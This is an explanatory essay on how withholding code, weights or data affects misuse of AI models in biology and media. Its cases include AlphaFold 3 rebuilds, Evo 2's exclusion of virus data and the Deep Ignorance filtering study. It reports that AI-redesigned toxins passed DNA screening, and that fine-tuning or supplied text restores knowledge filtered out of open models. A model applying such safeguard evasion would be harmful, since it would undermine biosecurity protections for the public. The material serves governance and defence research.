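Face-swapping software had no protection period. In late 2017 a Reddit user called Deepfakes began posting fake sexual videos of women, as VICE recounts in *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*. He put the faces of famous women onto other people's bodies, using a home computer, open-source code and publicly available footage, according to the security company Sophos. Another Reddit user then built an app that required no knowledge of AI, and thousands of people were soon making such videos. No laboratory could have prevented this by withholding a model, because the code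 and footage were already publicly available and the man who combined them wanted an audience. Reddit, Twitter and Discord responded with bans, which limited where people could share the videos but could not remove the software from anyone's computer. A fake video also harms its victim as soon as others see it, so there is no later step to guard, as there is with chemical synthesis. Controls have to target the people who make and distribute the videos, and the sites that host them.

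The third case needed little compute because somebody else had already done most of the training. Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, built their classifier on an existing face-recognition model. Developers train a base model like this on a very large general dataset, and others can then adapt it to a narrow task with little further computation. Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on a US dating site, and published their analysis code with an anonymised version of the data. Withholding the code or the data would have achieved little. Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note* cites two other teams that replicated the finding with data they had collected themselves, the first in 2019. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes* disputed what the classifier had detected,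 noting that the average photograph of a straight woman in the sample seemed to show eyeshadow, so the program may have relied on grooming more than on the shape of the face. This objection matters more for the science than for the danger, because a classifier that relies on make-up could still expose people through their profile pictures. The developer of a base model may thus have more control over such results than the researchers who adapt it, though only until its weights are public.

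### Guarding the later step: protein design and DNA screening

Protein design has the kind of checkpoint that Urbina and his co-authors found missing in chemistry. Laboratories usually order the DNA for a newly designed protein from specialist companies, many of which use software to screen orders for known hazards. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues tested this checkpoint while preparing for a workshop at the University of Washington. They used AI to redesign a well-known toxin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that virtually all the sequences passed the screening. At the workshop, the official who then led biosecurity at the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute their paper.

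The team deliberately kept quiet for about two years. Horvitz explains in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that they copied the way computer security experts treat a "zero-day", a flaw for which no repair exists yet. The finder tells those who can repair it before the public learns of it. Over ten months the team worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and officials to find weaknesses and distribute patches. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) then published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*, with Horvitz as the last author.

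The team had tested the software of four screening developers, and at first the systems missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After patching, each missed only a few percent, according to *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Temporary secrecy had allowed time to strengthen screening, a later step. A delay would not have helped the toxic-molecule team in the same way, because the chemical suppliers it worried about had no shared screening system to patch.

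The researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much of the work to publish. Some wanted everything in the open so that others could check and extend it, while others urged restraint. The researchers compromised by publishing the paper but handing the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that sorts them into tiers by hazard. The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries, and the highest contains the critical software.

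Any researcher may apply to IBBIS by stating their identity, their affiliation and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Neither the authors nor the journal makes that decision, as WBHM also reports in *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen. The researchers gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and it must pass the archive to another trusted organisation if it ever closes. Horvitz believes that *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse such an arrangement.

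These tiers should do little to stop a skilled user from generating new sequences without asking IBBIS, because protein-design programs are widely available. The same reasoning applied to the molecule generator. But the archive also draws on work that the team could do only because screening developers cooperated in confidence. An outsider with plenty of computing power would not get the same cooperation, so this part of the archive, like curated data, is hard to replace however cheap compute becomes. It should also become less useful to an attacker as patches spread, which fits the provision for declassifying it.

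Horvitz's account sets out the rules in detail but doesn't say how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused or how long it takes, so it is hard to judge whether the scheme stops people who would misuse the material or discourages legitimate researchers. A companion study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the immediate risk was modest. The researchers worked with harmless proteins in the laboratory and concluded that design programs could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped screening, and that checking the designs took considerable time, skill and money. The difficulty of turning a prediction into a working substance, which protected the public from the 40,000 molecules, was also present here, though it may lessen as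 the programs improve.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has since also proposed risk-based tiers of access to biological AI programs in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI already restricts its GPT-Rosalind model to trusted users, and Anthropic does the same with Claude Science. A company that keeps such a model on its own servers can cut off a user it no longer trusts. IBBIS instead hands over files, and once an approved scientist has them, only the signed agreement and the scientist's own care keep them from spreading.

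## AlphaFold 3: withheld code, public data and rapid rebuilding

When Google DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of biological molecules, in May 2024, people could use it only through a website. Six months later the company began sending the weights to academics whose applications it approved. By then other companies had built models of the same kind.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which affects what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Measuring this shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, whose code and weights DeepMind released, predicts it from the protein's amino acid sequence in minutes or hours. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

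*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program works. It divides the molecules into tokens, each of which is either an amino acid or nucleotide in a chain, or a single atom. For each pair of tokens, it stores 128 numbers describing how the two relate and revises them in 48 steps. A second part of the program starts with the atoms in random positions and repeatedly removes some of the randomness until a structure is left. Different random starts give different structures, so the program generates several and ranks them by its own estimate of their accuracy.

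One test used 428 measured structures of proteins with a small molecule attached. The researchers lined up the predicted and measured versions of the pocket that holds the molecule, then calculated how far the molecule's atoms were from their true positions:

RMSD = √[(1/n) × Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|²]

Here xᵢ is the predicted position of atom i, yᵢ is the measured position, and n is the number of atoms. A prediction passed if the result was below 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre). AlphaFold 3 did far better than the standard programs for this task, even though they used information from the measured protein structure and it did not. But it got the handedness of a molecule wrong in 4.4% of cases, and it sometimes predicted an ordered structure for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape.

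### A paper without a program

The AlphaFold 3 paper appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 with diagrams, training settings and pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps but cannot be run. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug discovery, withheld the code and the weights. Their free server was for non-commercial use only and accepted ten jobs a day, later 20. Users had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so a chemist could not test a new drug candidate.

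These limits made the claims hard to check. To get their best antibody results, the researchers had ranked predictions from 1,000 random starts. If each server job covered one start, repeating that for a single antibody would have taken 100 days.

Within a week, ten scientists had written to *Nature* in protest. In their letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues (2024) argued that so little disclosure was acceptable in an announcement on a company website but not in a scientific paper. They expected it to take months to turn the pseudocode into a working program, and doubted that anyone could fully validate the result without better access to the original. More than 1,050 people endorsed the letter.

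One of its signatories, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports that he asked repeatedly for the code and never received it. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, he told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised version.

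After the first 500 signatures, the companies promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They published the code on 11 November. *Nature*'s *Addendum* to the paper describes it as inference code, which runs a trained model. According to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, on request. Tom (2024) told a mailing list at the University of California, San Francisco, that approval took two or three days.

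### Commerce or biosecurity?

Two explanations for withholding the code circulated at the time. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, said the journal considers biosecurity implications when deciding whether authors must share code. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, gave *Nature* a commercial reason, saying the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to develop drugs. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reprints his remarks.

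DeepMind's safety assessment weakens the first explanation. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) consulted more than 50 experts and concluded, in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, that the company could safely release the model. They judged that it added no material risk beyond that of structure predictors that were already easy to obtain. They also pointed out that AlphaFold does not design new proteins, and that public databases already contained structures from viruses and other pathogens. The server blocked a small number of viral sequences, but they described this as a trial of screening methods for more powerful future models.

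The assessment accompanied the launch of a server, so DeepMind might still have considered publishing the weights more dangerous than offering the server. But *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the biochemists' society ASBMB, notes that the company never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason. When it later restricted the weights to academics, it again cited Isomorphic's business. Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 with pharmaceutical companies, and a public copy would have helped its competitors.

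Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reports that the decision by Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, to give AlphaFold away had also caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little revenue. The case therefore shows how long a company could keep a commercial advantage. It provides no evidence that withholding the model prevented any harm, though a competitor and a wrongdoer would have had to do the same technical work to rebuild it.

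### The rebuilds

Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University, which had already made a trainable version of AlphaFold 2 called OpenFold, started rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode almost immediately. Others finished sooner, including the Chinese technology company Baidu, with HelixFold3, and the American start-up Chai Discovery, with Chai-1. Several companies already had open tools based on AlphaFold 3 when DeepMind released its code in November, according to Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024), a summary of *Nature*'s report.

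Boltz-1, from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also appeared in 2024. It gained users partly because of AlphaFold 3's terms of use. *CONFIDE* (2025), which presents a method for spotting invented structures, used Boltz-1 for its experiments, citing copyright restrictions on AlphaFold 3.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released its rebuild, Protenix, in January 2025. Later that year the MIT scientists published Boltz-2, which went beyond copying AlphaFold 3. It could also predict how tightly a drug binds to a protein, which chemists usually estimate with slow physics simulations. OpenFold3, from the consortium that includes AlQuraishi's group, followed in October, about 17 months after the group began work. Even with the pseudocode, some experienced teams needed much longer than others.

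By February 2026, copies of AlphaFold 3 had come close to fully matching it, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. That month ByteDance released Protenix-v1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports ByteDance's claim that this was the first open model to beat AlphaFold 3 across a range of tests while using the same training-data cut-off date, model size and computing budget per prediction.

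Those conditions matter because a model trained on newer structures may have had very similar structures to the test set in its training data, and a model that generates more predictions for each structure has more chances to produce an accurate one. On antibodies, AlphaFold 3's accuracy kept improving up to 1,000 random seeds. However, ByteDance was assessing its own product.

The length of the protection period depends on how good a copy has to be:

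| Event | Date | Months after the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies have open tools based on AlphaFold 3 | by 11 November 2024 | 6 at most |
| Approved academics can get the original weights | 11 November 2024 | 6 |
| ByteDance releases Protenix | January 2025 | 8 |
| ByteDance claims to beat the original on equal terms | February 2026 | 21 |

Six months is the fairest figure for how long it took to reproduce AlphaFold 3 if a rough equivalent is enough, the same standard used in the estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3. A drug company would have counted differently, because it could not use the original at all and had to check whether each copy's licence allowed commercial work.

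### A full description and a small model

With the pseudocode, the rebuilders did not have to discover the method themselves, and it was simpler than AlphaFold 2's. AlphaFold 2 used a separate set of axes for each amino acid and side-chain angles, and its training needed carefully tuned penalties for chemically implausible structures. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 needed none of these. They also published AlphaFold 3's predictions for the 428 test structures, which partly answered the protesters' worry about validation because rebuilders could compare their results with the original's, case by case.

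Rebuilding AlphaFold 3 took a moderate amount of computing. Protenix-v1 has 368 million parameters, about a quarter as many as GPT-2, while GPT-3 has nearly 500 times as many. Parameter counts understate the computation in a model of this type, since a fragment of 384 tokens has 147,456 ordered pairs and the program updates all of them 48 times. *HelixFold* (2022), an earlier rebuild, gives a better idea of the cost. It reproduced AlphaFold 2 in 23,188 GPU-hours, which would have cost about $67,000 at the $2.90 an hour that Google charged for an A100 that year. Spreading the work over more chips shortened the training but raised the total to 40,063 GPU-hours.

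AlphaFold 3 is a different model and may have needed several times as much computing as HelixFold. But even ten times HelixFold's figure would be less than half of the 560,000 A100-hours estimated for GPT-3. A well-funded start-up can pay for that much computing, and a smaller team can look for a sponsor, as the volunteers who reproduced language models did. *IntFold* (2025), which describes another model of this type, acknowledges a cloud company for providing computing resources.

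More computing would not necessarily have produced a better model. Some of AlphaFold 3's abilities peaked early in training and then declined. The training data had too few measured structures for these tasks, and Abramson and colleagues think the model was probably memorising them. They changed how often they trained on each kind of example and stopped training when a weighted average of the scores was best.

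### The Protein Data Bank

Nearly all those measurements came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists have deposited structures since 1971. The archive held around 200,000 structures when AlphaFold 3 appeared. For each one, somebody had to obtain the molecule, measure it with X-rays or an electron microscope, and work out where the atoms were. No start-up could have produced this curated data in six months, but it gave DeepMind no protection because researchers had already done the work, largely with public money, and anyone could download the result.

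The rest of the training data was also public. DeepMind used free databases of protein and RNA sequences and added structures predicted by earlier versions of AlphaFold. Training on those predictions led the new model to represent regions with no fixed shape as long, loose loops instead of false compact structures. The earlier versions were freely available, so anyone rebuilding the model could generate the same kind of examples.

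### Structures in company archives

Drug companies have protein structures that they have never published. Many show a protein with a candidate drug attached, which is just what a model needs to learn for drug discovery. A company has little reason to publish them, because competitors could see from them which targets and molecules it is working on.

Companies can train a shared model without showing each other these files, by a technique known as federated learning. A coordinator sends every member a copy of the model, each member trains its copy on its own structures, and only the changed weights go back. In the standard version, the coordinator then averages them:

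w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights returned by company k, nₖ is the number of examples it used, and n is the total number of examples used by all members. The coordinator sends out the averaged weights w and the cycle repeats. Each company benefits from the others' measurements, but weights can reveal something about the data used to train them, so members still need safeguards.

Companies need one of the rebuilds to train a model like AlphaFold 3 in this way. AlQuraishi said in 2024 that an independent version of AlphaFold 3 would let people train variants on private collections, which DeepMind's terms and inference code did not allow companies to do. Drug Discovery Online (2025) reported that the pharmaceutical company Eli Lilly is expected to offer outsiders some of its models by federated learning through its TuneLab programme. If companies that train a model together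 keep the resulting weights to themselves, an outsider with the same code and plenty of chips would still lack the training data.

### IsoDDE, a successor without a recipe

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug design engine that succeeds AlphaFold 3 and remains entirely proprietary. In a self-published result, the company claims that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Its 27-page technical report contains little about how to build such a system. AlQuraishi called it an advance on the scale of an "AlphaFold4" and added that outsiders knew nothing of the details.

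Specialists disagree about whether private data explains the gain. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals said Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to work with drug companies and perhaps obtain their structures, so nobody outside could tell how much the extra data had contributed. Isomorphic's director of machine learning said its strategy included public data, synthetic data and data it would try to license. Its president, Max Jaderberg, credited a mixture of compute, data and algorithms, and said the versions built for work with partners used different data from the version in the report.

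Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, doubts that proprietary data was essential. His own team was still making gains with public structures, and he expected to match and then surpass IsoDDE. AlphaFold 3 lends his view some support, because its large improvement came mainly from a better method trained on public data. IsoDDE's accuracy on molecules very unlike those in its training set impressed AlQuraishi most, and it also suggested to him that Isomorphic had found something new in the method.

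Others are already trying to build an open counterpart. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) cites OpenDDE, an "open-source drug discovery engine" that Aureka Research has put online. Such projects only need to rediscover a method if Corso is right, but if the gain came from private structures, they will need a drug company's cooperation or years of new measurements, which cheaper chips can't replace.

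## Evo 2 and the virus data left out of its training

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released nearly everything about Evo 2, a DNA model it announced in February 2025 with NVIDIA, Stanford University and other partners. Anyone may download the weights, code and training data, whereas Isomorphic Labs published almost nothing about how it built IsoDDE. Evo 2's developers did not want a public model that could help someone design a virus dangerous to people, so they withheld that capability by removing a large class of viruses from the data before training began.

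Evo 2 learned much as GPT-2 did, by predicting the next item in a sequence, but its items are the four chemical letters of DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe two main versions in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. They trained the larger one on 9.3 trillion letters. It can process up to a million letters at once. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* puts the number of genomes in the training data at more than 128,000.

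Training Evo 2 took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times as much as GPT-3. At the 2022 chip price in Cottier's formula, that compute would cost nearly $6 million, not counting idle time or trial runs. Because the weights are public, others can use the model without paying to train it.

It also spared them a lot of curation. The genomes came mostly from public databases, but the developers found that training on long stretches of raw animal and plant DNA, most of which lies outside genes, gave poor results. They kept one representative from each group of near-identical genomes, concentrated on the regions around genes, and gave repetitive stretches a tenth of the usual weight. They published the finished collection as OpenGenome2.

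Evo 2's training data includes no viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). It does include bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. NVIDIA's comparison of the two models lists the same exclusion for Evo, Evo 2's smaller predecessor. After Evo was published, outside experts warned about possible misuse, and Arc's team worked with them on the safeguards for Evo 2.

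Excluding data from training does not require a guarded server or a committee to approve users. It also does not change the size of the training run, so a law based only on training compute would apply to Evo 2 in the same way with or without the virus data.

### Testing what the model had missed

Brixi and colleagues checked in three ways that the exclusion had worked. They first measured perplexity, the score that revealed the faults in Leahy's GPT-2. A model that guessed at random among DNA's four letters would have a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the genomes of eukaryotic viruses, which means it predicted them badly.

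The second test concerned mutations. Evo 2 assigns a probability p to any stretch of DNA, and researchers can use this to score a change:

S = log p(mutated sequence) − log p(original sequence)

A strongly negative S means the mutation makes the sequence look less like those the model learned from. Such mutations often damage the gene. Brixi and colleagues compared these scores with laboratory measurements of how well mutated proteins work. Evo 2 was competitive with the best specialised protein models on bacterial and human proteins, but its scores did not correlate with the measurements for proteins from viruses that infect people.

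Finally, the team deliberately tried to get the model to produce proteins from human viruses. The results were effectively random.

ESM3, a model that generates proteins, is a second example. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the developers of ESM3's open version filtered viral sequences and sequences from organisms on official lists of dangerous agents out of the training data. The filtered model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses.

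Simple omission had failed with Campbell and colleagues' chemical data, but excluding viruses from Evo 2's training data worked as its designers intended, at least in the released model. Evo 2 was still trained on bacteriophages and the genomes of many of the excluded viruses' hosts, but these did not make up for the missing data.

### How long such a gap can last

The virus sequences left out of Evo 2's training are in public databases. The model's weights are public too, so someone who wants to add the missing capability does not have to repeat the original training run. Expensive compute and scarce data, which delayed copies of other models, are therefore not barriers here. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a specific task might get round their precaution.

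*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work, some of it by members of the Evo 2 team, found that further training can partly close the gap left by the excluded virus data. Predicting viral sequences better is still far from producing a working virus, but excluding the data cannot provide lasting protection on its own.

Other developers can also include viruses in their training data. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* presents LucaVirus, a model built for virology, and mentions biosafety among the reasons general biological models had been of limited use in the field. Excluding viruses thus makes these models less useful to people who study vaccines or crop diseases. The developers of Protein Set Transformer, another model trained on viruses, assessed the danger themselves and judged it low,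 partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in their data infect humans. They may well be right, but each laboratory is making this decision on its own. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on both Evo 2 and the data-control proposals described below, complained that developers had no expert-backed guide to which datasets are risky, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026).

Testing only the finished model can therefore make a release look safer than it is. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on how to govern the period before release, recommends that evaluators also consider what a model could do with additional data. For an open model, they have to do this before the weights are public. Evo 2's weights had been public for about a year when *Nature* published the journal version of its paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with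 Evo 2* (2026).

### Deep Ignorance: filtering a language model's reading

Language models can learn about biological weapons from ordinary text. Developers usually teach the model after training to refuse certain questions, but users can undo this in an open-weight model. EleutherAI, which had once called it futile to keep language models from bad actors, worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford to try leaving the relevant text out of the training data instead.

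In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, training one takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of Evo 2's compute. The models had the same design but different training data, so the team could attribute differences in their knowledge to the data filter.

The filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist terms, which was about 8% of the main training text. In the strictest version, the team discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, used for the last 50 billion tokens, the team kept the flagged documents that a small language model classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute.

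The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the published test, compared with 25% for chance, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not lower the models' scores in unrelated subjects.

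O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on relevant scientific papers. Earlier safeguards for open models had usually failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the longest such test the team knew of.

That is a large improvement, but the test was small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. The result shows that filtering can hinder a casual user, but not how well it would work against a well-funded one. Tests on models of this size also can't establish whether a much larger model could infer more from what remains after filtering.

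Filtering failed when the models were given the missing information at the time of use. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could read the facts they lacked in the summaries. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards the team tested withstood further training and supplied text at the same time.

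O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help, which limits the harm. They see an advantage for models that run on a company's own server, because the company could keep hazardous material out of the weights and connect the model to a separate library for users it trusts. Several large developers say they filter training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

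### Biosecurity data levels

Both kinds of exclusion depend on the missing information being hard to get elsewhere. In February 2026, a group that included Pannu and Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, published a proposal in *Science* to control the information itself. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

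The proposal sorts biological data into five biosecurity data levels, or BDLs. The name echoes the safety levels of laboratories, but the two scales are unrelated. Bloomfield and colleagues set out the levels in more detail in their longer paper:

| Level | Data it would cover | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | none |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | managed access, with a record of use |
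| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains | screening in advance |

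At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system that holds the data. They would submit programs and receive only results that had passed a check. If they trained a model there on highly hazardous data, they could not take the weights away. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to study patient records. These systems rarely have enough chips for a large training run, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for a shared one that small laboratories could use.

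BDL-1 covers almost exactly the data that Arc left out of Evo 2. But the rules would apply only to new data, because copies of existing sequences can't be recalled. BDL-1 would therefore do little to preserve the gap in Evo 2's training data, and the case for the scheme rests mainly on its higher levels.

### Why new measurements are the better target

Levels 2 to 4 deal mostly with functional data, which records what a virus or one of its parts does. For example, an experiment might change a protein in many places and measure the effect of each change. Bloomfield and colleagues expect functional data to matter most, because so much happens between a gene and an infected animal that a model would struggle to predict the outcome from the genetic sequence alone.

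Functional data is also expensive because producing it requires experiments. The costly measurements behind AlphaFold 3 were already public, but new datasets can be kept in controlled storage from the start. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggest that data controls may be among the most effective measures available when computing and code are easy to get. They add that controlling the most hazardous measurements would let developers release open models with less worry about what others might train them to do.

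The scheme's weak point is its assumption that sequences are not enough without functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict the fitness of viruses without such data, and that the levels would need revision if this approach keeps improving. Evo 2 is a reason for concern because it learned from DNA alone, with no laboratory measurements of what mutations do, and could predict the effects of mutations in bacterial and human proteins. If a future model did the same for viruses, the sequences already in public databases would matter more than the scheme assumes.

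It is also unclear how broad the controls must be. Jaime Yassif of NTI, the non-profit that proposed tiers of access to biological AI programs, supports managed access to the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. She considers it an open question whether restricting data on human pathogens would be enough. A broader rule could prevent more misuse, but it would also hinder much more ordinary biology. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, which accompanies an interview with Pannu, gives an estimate of 1% for the share of data that the present proposal would restrict.

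### Objections from open science

Biologists have good reason to distrust restrictions on data access. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already screens requests for human genetic data to protect privacy, and its committees can take months. Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that some decisions seem arbitrary, with little or no chance of appeal. They propose giving applicants a guaranteed timetable and an independent appeal, and putting a new Pathogen Data Board in charge so that the agency that funds the research does not also regulate it. The board would write specific rules about virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data, so that local committees would have less to debate.

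The scheme would face its hardest test in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, considers how such controls would have affected early 2020, when scientists needed to share data on a new virus quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That should help once officials recognise the outbreak, but the first days may have passed by then, and researchers may also need older restricted data on related viruses.

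The same academic raises a more mundane problem with NTI's plan for AI programs in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). University promotion committees took years to start rewarding scientists who publish free software, and most would give little credit for a controlled release, which also costs money to maintain. The objection applies to data too. A laboratory that has to pay for safeguards and gets no recognition for them will want to classify its results as harmless. Under the proposal, the lead scientist makes the first classification and a committee reviews it.

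Controls could also shut out scientists in poorer countries, a risk that the *Science* proposal acknowledges. They would fail if one country with large laboratories published what the others restricted, because a single public copy of a dataset ends the protection. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that the scheme can work in the long run only if all such countries adopt similar rules.

Good data management does not require open access, though. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) notes that data can have access controls and still meet the field's standards for being easy to find and reuse. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposes managed access partly to get more use out of American biological data, which is now scattered across incompatible collections.

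### What governments have done

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* urges Congress to create a single point of entry to high-quality biological data and set standards that make the data ready for AI models. A federal bill has the same general aim, according to MichBio's *New Federal Legislation Targets "AI-ready" Biological Data to Accelerate Drug Development*, which contrasts the fragmented American system with China's centralised data platforms. Both aims are compatible with restricting a small class of virus data, but a single entry point would make any mistake in classification easier to exploit.

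The strictest recent measure, which applies to experiments, is a government-wide policy that the NIH announced on 28 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that could make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways, with serious consequences for society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* reports that the policy replaces the 2024 rules on such research and covers any biological agent, whereas the earlier approach relied mainly on lists. Institutions that break the rules can lose funding for up to five years.

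This policy may affect training data more than its subject suggests, because it bans some of the experiments that would otherwise produce BDL-4 data. The funding ban does not cover work that private or foreign sponsors pay for, although institutions with federal money must monitor some of it. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues want data rules to bind all scientists, whoever funds them.

On 19 August the NIH followed with a draft biosafety policy, open for comment until 19 October. According to the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the final version will replace guidelines that are nearly 50 years old and widen their scope from genetic engineering to all biohazards. Bloomfield and colleagues had suggested that if Congress was slow to act, the NIH could write the first data rules, as it wrote the original guidelines in the 1970s.

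## Alpaca: copying a chatbot's answers instead of building a dataset

A company that pays people to write good answers for a chatbot to learn from has limited control over the results, because anyone who uses the chatbot can collect answers shaped by that work. In March 2023 a group at Stanford University collected such answers from an OpenAI model and used them to build a chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600.

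### Forty contractors

GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story ideas, as if continuing a list of writing exercises. To get useful replies, developers tune a base model such as GPT-3 on examples of instructions and good responses.

OpenAI had people make the examples for InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. It chose them partly by how well their judgements agreed with the researchers', then trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

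The contractors first wrote sample responses to prompts, and OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. For a larger set of prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses. Ranking K responses settles K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. OpenAI used these to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). For each pair, training reduced

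loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here y₁ is the response the contractor preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ turns the difference between their scores into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher. Finally, OpenAI trained the tuned GPT-3 to write responses that the reward model scored highly.

| Stage | Training prompts | Contractors' work |
|---|---|---|
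| Imitating sample responses | 12,725 | writing the responses |
| Training the reward model | 33,207 | ranking four to nine responses per prompt |
| Tuning against the reward model | 31,144 | none |

Judging by their average lengths, the sample responses totaled about 620,000 tokens, or two millionths of the text GPT-3 was trained on. Yet the contractors preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred the tuned model 85% of the time.

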